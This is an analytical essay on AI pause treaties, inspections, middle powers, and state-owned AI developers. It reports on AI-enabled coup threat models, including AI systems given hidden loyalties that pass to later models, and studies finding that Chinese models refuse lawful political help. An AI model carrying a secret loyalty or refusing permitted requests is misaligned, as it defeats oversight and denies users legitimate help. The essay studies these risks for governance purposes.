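*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. About four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas spreading, so its progress slows as it gets closer and has less left to copy.

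Those 12 months are also the time the leader has to detect and respond to a secret advance. That time shrinks even if both countries comply with the pause, because they keep adding chips. After 12 months of compliance, a cheating follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after 24 months, in 5.7.

Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for a race and 3.2 for a secret advance that goes unanswered. If inspectors catch a secret advance in time, the result is a race. If the chance of that is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which is less than 2.5 once q exceeds about 32%. Inspections can therefore deter cheating without being certain to catch it, but with a 32% chance of detection, about two in three secret advances would still succeed.

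Inspectors with less time must find cheats faster to keep the chance at 32%, which costs more. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs each country 0.86 at the start of the pause and 1.80 after 24 months. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race, and the cost passes that level at month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
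|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not worth starting |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Not worth starting |

The months depend on invented values, and Gan doesn't offer them as forecasts. The example also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive, although the leader would still reach the model's final level of capability first if it restarted on schedule. Gan uses a scenario with much higher risks for the rest of the model. In that scenario, the leader would at first fear a race too much to respond to cheating, so the agreement would be workable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

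Inspections could remain affordable with more countries involved. If every country inspected every other separately, two countries would need one mutual arrangement and six would need 15. A shared inspectorate would visit each country once on behalf of all the others, so each country's bill might stay about the same. The inspectors would still need permission to visit more places, including countries without an AI developer. Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, so an inspectorate that couldn't enter data centres in Malaysia, for example, might miss a secret Chinese programme.

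If leading developers paused under a treaty, a national developer outside it might take longer to catch up than the time by which it trailed them. Under the simplest version of Gan's formula, a developer that is one year behind and gets four-fifths of its progress from the leaders would need about two years to catch up, while one that relied entirely on its own research would need only one. Weak programmes that adapt other developers' models therefore give the leaders plenty of time to pause before they are caught, while a programme with strong research of its own gives them much less.

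### What the nuclear treaty traded

Middle powers might refuse to join an agreement that left the best AI permanently under American and Chinese control. Those with a developer of their own could demand something in return for stopping that developer. The obvious precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. It let the five countries that had already tested weapons keep them. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. All members also promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

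An AI treaty could copy this exchange. Middle powers would agree not to train models above a certain amount of compute. In return, the leading AI countries would guarantee them access to the best models and accept limits on their own AI development.

The NPT negotiations offer some support for the view that countries with something to give up are listened to. Sweden, which had done research towards a bomb, and India, which had a serious nuclear programme, were among the non-aligned countries that pressed for the disarmament promise.

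India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 2008, after American lobbying, the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their usual restrictions. India thus got access to civilian nuclear technology without giving up its weapons, which could encourage other governments to build before they negotiate.

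But a country doesn't need the technology to be a useful broker. Ireland had no nuclear weapons programme when it sponsored the 1961 United Nations (UN) resolution that led towards the NPT. A country trusted by both the United States and China might be a better broker between them than one whose developer competes with their companies. Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical skill for the role, although China may not see a close American ally as neutral.

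The NPT also has serious limits. All five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

Limiting a national programme in exchange for access to foreign technology would be riskier with AI than with nuclear power. A nuclear reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, but a supplier can switch off a hosted model within minutes. A country that had closed its AI developer would then need years to rebuild the team. It could protect itself by insisting on stored copies of the models and the right to keep a small research programme.

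If the leaders' models kept improving, a country that agreed not to build its own would also be giving up something increasingly valuable. An agreement would therefore have to limit the leaders from the start. The nuclear powers could easily postpone the disarmament they promised in the NPT because the treaty set no deadline for it.

Most middle powers have little to offer at present by agreeing to limit their own AI development. The United States would gain almost nothing if a country stopped training models two years behind the frontier. It might place more value on permission to inspect that country's data centres, or on help in keeping chips away from countries that broke the agreement. Countries that could offer either would have a reason to be heard whether or not they had a national developer.

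### What governments and companies had agreed by late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit its development. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a new dialogue would meet by November. Both governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments did not agree on a name for the dialogue. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Donald Trump dislikes the term "AI", while Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue.

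US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could later help countries pace AI development, since they can't agree on a safe level of capability without a shared way to measure it.

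Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chinese state media gave a similar but broader account, saying Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Neither account mentions inspections or a limit on training.

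At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed global AI regulation, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Xi's call for U.S.-China coordination on safety sounds more cooperative, but he hasn't publicly offered to slow Chinese developers either.

This is fairly strong evidence that the number of national programmes isn't the main obstacle today. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, haven't agreed to a limit between themselves, and closing every developer in Europe, Korea and India wouldn't change that. The coalition example would become more relevant if the two countries wanted a limit but found several other developers close behind them.

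Middle powers are mostly places where the US and Chinese governments carry on their disputes. The US government announced its November chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. An AI treaty would need countries such as Malaysia and Brazil to cooperate with inspections of their data centres, so making rules about those data centres without these countries is a poor start.

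The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves out middle powers, so it doesn't cover Mistral, Cohere or the teams in South Korea's contest. It also has no penalties, as Gan notes in the study of racing companies. In the coalition example, a lone racer still gains 3 if the promise carries no penalties. Foreign developers could volunteer for audits similar to the Accord's, which would give their governments a better claim to help write the next version of the agreement.

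The calls to pace frontier AI development also came mainly from American companies and their staff, and the employees addressed their statement to the US government. Middle powers could still help with the tools the employees asked for. Methods of verifying what a data centre is doing would be useful to both superpowers, and Dutch or Japanese engineers could work on them without training a large model.

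Middle powers have had the most influence at the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, although neither has a frontier developer. Their success supports the view that middle powers can broker agreements, but not the claim that they need their own frontier models to do so.

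The UN process covers only non-military AI, and neither the panel nor the dialogue can order anyone to slow down. But it gives countries without a developer a place to object before the US and China settle the rules between themselves. The panel could also help with the problem in the coalition example, where one government that underestimates the danger of catastrophe can ruin an agreement. Governments are more likely to reach a similar view of the risk if they start from a scientific assessment that they helped set up.

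## State-owned AI in autocracies and power at home

A national AI developer can spread power among countries while concentrating it within its own. A developer that makes Saudi Arabia less dependent on Washington still answers to the Saudi state. If the crown prince can use it to watch, persuade or replace people who might oppose him, it also increases his power at home. Most arguments about national developers leave out this effect because they treat each country as a single actor.

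### People who can refuse

Rulers need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy running, and all of them can refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, and within hours enough lawmakers had got inside to vote down the decree.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this restraint. It discusses AI systems far more capable than today's, which could control robots that replace soldiers and beat top human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning. A leader with enough of these systems could seize or keep power with hardly any human supporters.

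Automating only part of an army could make a leader's power grab much less likely to fail. As an invented example, suppose a president sends ten units to shut down a parliament, each has an independent 20% chance of refusing, and the operation fails if at least three refuse. It then fails about 32% of the time. If machines that always obey replace five of the units, it fails about 6% of the time. Real soldiers also watch each other, so one refusal can lead to many more, and machines would stop refusals from spreading.

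Forethought names three things that would raise the risk of a coup: AI systems that openly obey one leader, AI systems with a secret loyalty, and exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

Open obedience is the risk that state ownership worsens most. The leader who commands the army would also control the company that decides whom the army's AI obeys. Anthropic, a private company, could refuse the Pentagon and then fight the resulting punishment in court. Managers of a company chaired by the head of government would find it much harder to refuse him.

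The effect on secret loyalties is less clear. Forethought thinks the heads of AI companies are the people most likely to create them. A chief executive could order the company's AI to build a hidden loyalty into its next model, and that model would pass the loyalty on to later ones, including some that the army buys. A state that owns the company can inspect its work, and a country that trains its own model has less to fear from a foreign developer. But an autocrat can also forbid anyone else to inspect the model, and would then have to trust his own engineers not to have made it loyal to somebody else.

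A government can have a large advantage over its citizens even if its best AI model trails those abroad. In a domestic struggle, the advantage depends on which models the ruler's opponents can use. If the government blocks foreign models and keeps its own best one for the security services, it has exclusive access to the strongest model available in the country.

### Who controls the developers

| Developer | Owner | Who chairs it | How the government can direct it |
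|---|---|---|---|
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | PIF 51%, Aramco 49% | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | Ownership and the chair |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | Investors including Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, and Microsoft | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser | State investment and the chair |
| Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models (United Arab Emirates) | Abu Dhabi's government | — | It is a public body |
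| Sber, which makes GigaChat (Russia) | Russian state 50% plus one share; other shareholders | Anton Siluanov, the finance minister | A majority of votes |
| Private developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot (China) | Mostly founders and private investors | — | Registration, content rules and inspections |

Humain has the simplest chain of command. The crown prince is prime minister and chairs both Humain and PIF, Humain's majority owner, according to MEED's *PIF launches AI investment arm* (2025). PIF announced that Humain has absorbed another AI company the fund owned, so the government now has one fewer separate supplier. This shows who could order Humain to help with censorship or policing, but it isn't evidence that anyone has.

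G42's customers provide somewhat more evidence. Its subsidiary Presight openly sells data analysis for public safety to governments. That can mean finding stolen cars or following dissidents, and you can't tell which from a sales brochure. In 2019 American officials told the New York Times that ToTok, a messaging app with links to G42, was a spying tool for the Emirati government. The app's makers denied this. Neither case involves Falcon, which anyone can download.

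Sber is a bank with private customers and shareholders, so it has commercial reasons to make GigaChat useful. Russia has punished "discrediting" the armed forces since 2022, so any company offering a chatbot there, state-owned or private, has a reason to keep it from discussing the war.

China shows how much control a government can have over AI without owning the developer. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services that could shape public opinion or help people mobilise must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS.

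Officials enforce these rules. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu describe a 2025 campaign in which the internet regulator had companies change their training data and improve their filters for politically sensitive content.

### Facial recognition and protest

The best evidence that AI can strengthen an autocrat comes from facial recognition, an older technology. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied it in China by matching local unrest with government purchases. The data included 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog.

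They found that local police bought more facial recognition after unrest, mostly in the following quarter, along with more high-resolution cameras. To test whether it worked, they looked at how much unrest increased in weather that makes protests more likely. Comparing places with and without the technology would have been misleading, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The weather had a smaller effect on unrest where police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other government agencies made no such difference, which suggests that the policing tools were responsible.

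Police departments with more of the technology also later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is a small but measured example of a government needing fewer people to keep control, though it falls far short of replacing armed forces with robots.

The suppliers benefited too. Within two years of its first contract with police in an area with recent unrest, a company was producing about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. It was also three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression at home thus helped fund products that other governments could buy.

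Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. Their data also end before ChatGPT's release. Since then, the government has extended its controls to language models, which can refuse to help people organise a protest before any camera records them.

### What Chinese models refuse to do

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, usually 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five American models refused less than 3% of the time. Some answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

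The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't explain all of it. ChatGLM, the model with the 10% refusal rate, was the only Chinese one released before the 2023 rules took effect. This suggests the rules may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM came from a university background and may have differed for other reasons. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

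Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a cleverer design in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented country, changing only the names of the cities and the government.

| Where the activity takes place | Refusals by four Chinese models | Refusals by four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
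| A foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| An invented country | 29% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city, but when the city was Chinese, it refused and directed the user to official channels. The American models were also more cautious about China, though by much less, so Chinese censorship may not explain the whole gap.

The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. They refused 24% of requests to express support for a government and 54% of requests to organise people in support of it. For criticism, the figures were 42% and 66%. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors also cared more about collective action than about criticism.

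These models could distinguish critical opinions from calls to protest. When Liu and colleagues asked them only to classify the requests, the three that never refused classified 95% of the critical opinions as containing no attempt to organise anybody. So when the models refuse to help write a critical statement, they probably aren't mistaking it for a call to protest. The developers may find it safer to block too much than too little.

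A broader comparison by Liu and colleagues was inconclusive. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but randomly relabelling the models produced a difference at least that large 24% of the time. The difference also disappeared when they left out two of the American models. So there is good evidence that Chinese models treat Chinese politics differently, but only weak evidence that they refuse political requests in general more than other harmful ones.

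Counting refusals can also miss much of the censorship. When given political requests in Chinese, the Chinese models avoided helping without openly refusing in 23% of their answers, compared with 2% in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek rarely refused outright, but that on sensitive subjects its final answers often left out critical material from its visible reasoning and added official language.

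*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 inherited its censorship. A country that adapts a Chinese model could therefore inherit Beijing's restrictions and then add its own. Humain's humain-m3 is an obvious candidate for a test because MiniMax, a Chinese company, built it. An auditor could reuse Liu and colleagues' method with Saudi, Chinese and invented cities.

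### Influence without a developer

A government can also affect models that it neither owns nor regulates. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a widely available training dataset for text that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found matching passages in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Up to 24% of documents that mentioned certain leaders and institutions contained matches.

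The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on scripted Chinese news. After training on 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. The experiment can't reproduce how a company trains a commercial model, and recently added text tends to have an unusually strong influence.

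However, commercial models show the same pattern. Human judges who compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. Across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language, models from OpenAI and Anthropic generally gave more favourable answers about the government in the local language where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the team has since repeated the test with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, with the same result.

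Waight and colleagues have no evidence that any government did this deliberately. But their results weaken the argument that a national developer can reflect its society's values by using better local text. Where the state controls the press, much of that text reflects the government's values, and a developer that relies on it more heavily than OpenAI does could produce a more pro-government model even if no one orders the developer to do so.

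### Would autocrats have these tools anyway?

An autocrat can watch or censor people without a national developer. Private companies sold the facial recognition that Beraja and colleagues studied, and some of them export it. Any government can also download an open-weight model and use it to read intercepted messages. Closing Humain would probably make little difference to today's surveillance.

Ownership matters more where a supplier might object or leave. A foreign company can refuse a contract, and its government can block a sale. A state that can train, change and run its own model depends on fewer outsiders. This makes the state less vulnerable to US government pressure, as supporters of national developers want, but it also removes one of the few outside restraints on how the state treats its own people.

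Outside suppliers aren't a very strong restraint. Humain still needs American chips, so the US government could make licences depend on how Saudi Arabia uses them. But Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive named Humain among the customers driving the company's growth, and Nvidia has little commercial reason to ask for such conditions. The US government has also worried more about Gulf companies passing chips to China than about the treatment of Saudi dissidents.

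Gulf money could still give other countries more choices. Bilal Baloch argues in an Atlantic Council article (2026) that capital independent of Washington and Beijing offers a way around their control over who can use frontier models. He puts Gulf sovereign funds' spending on AI and digital infrastructure at more than $23 billion in 2025. Baloch is a partner in an Abu Dhabi investment fund, so he has an interest in the argument, but he concedes that the Gulf still buys its chips and frontier models from the United States and China. A good Arabic model made in Abu Dhabi could help a hospital in Jordan even if it doesn't help Emirati dissidents.

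Foreign models may also help people get around censorship at home. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models on political figures in six languages. Models from all three groups showed some censorship, but developers mostly tailored it to their own country's audience. If so, a Russian might learn more about Russian politics from a Chinese model, and a Chinese user more about China from a French one. Having many developers disperses power in this case, as long as people can reach the foreign models, but China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023.

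### The same danger in a democracy

Forethought's argument applies to democracies as well as autocracies. An elected president could put AI throughout the government, tell it to give priority to his instructions and replace officials who objected. A national developer under his control would make this easier, because he wouldn't have to find a company willing to help. South Korea's model contest leaves development to private firms, which is safer in this respect, though the government can still eliminate a team that displeases it.

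Democracies have more ways to limit the danger. Forethought recommends several, including buying military AI from more than one supplier. If three companies each provide a third of an army's systems and one has hidden a loyalty in its model, the other two-thirds can still resist. This works only if the models are separate, because three companies that adapt the same foreign model could all inherit any hidden loyalty in it. Buying from several honest suppliers also doesn't help if all their systems openly obey the same president.

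Preventing that requires rules on whom the AI obeys. Forethought describes a military system trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no instruction on what to do when they conflict. Before the army buys such systems, a legislature could require them to refuse plainly illegal orders, and could bar any one person from commanding enough of them to stage a coup. Judging what is illegal in a constitutional crisis would still be hard, so requiring several officials to approve any use of armed systems at home may be more reliable than depending on the AI's judgement.

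A legislature also needs the power to see what instructions the government has given its models, and staff who understand the technology. If a minister can appoint and dismiss the developer's whole board, the legislature will tend to hear only what the minister wants. Splitting those appointments between parties would make it harder for the government to use a public developer as its tool.

Independent auditors need access to the model's parameters, training data and code as well as its answers, and they should report to parliament or a court. To test for political bias, they could adapt Liu and colleagues' experiment by swapping the governing party's name for the opposition's and checking whether the model still helps, and whether it gives one side worse advice without saying so. A national model that trails foreign ones may be easier to audit because its auditors could use a better foreign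 model to examine it, whereas a leading developer's auditors would probably have only weaker ones.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. Some would be harder to remove than others, and a president who dismissed the auditors or merged the suppliers would at least alert opponents while soldiers and officials could still refuse orders. The safeguards therefore have to be in place before governments replace those soldiers and officials with AI. An autocrat who chairs the developer and appoints its auditors doesn't need to take such steps, so his opponents wouldn't get that warning. Access to models he doesn't control would protect his citizens more than these safeguards would.
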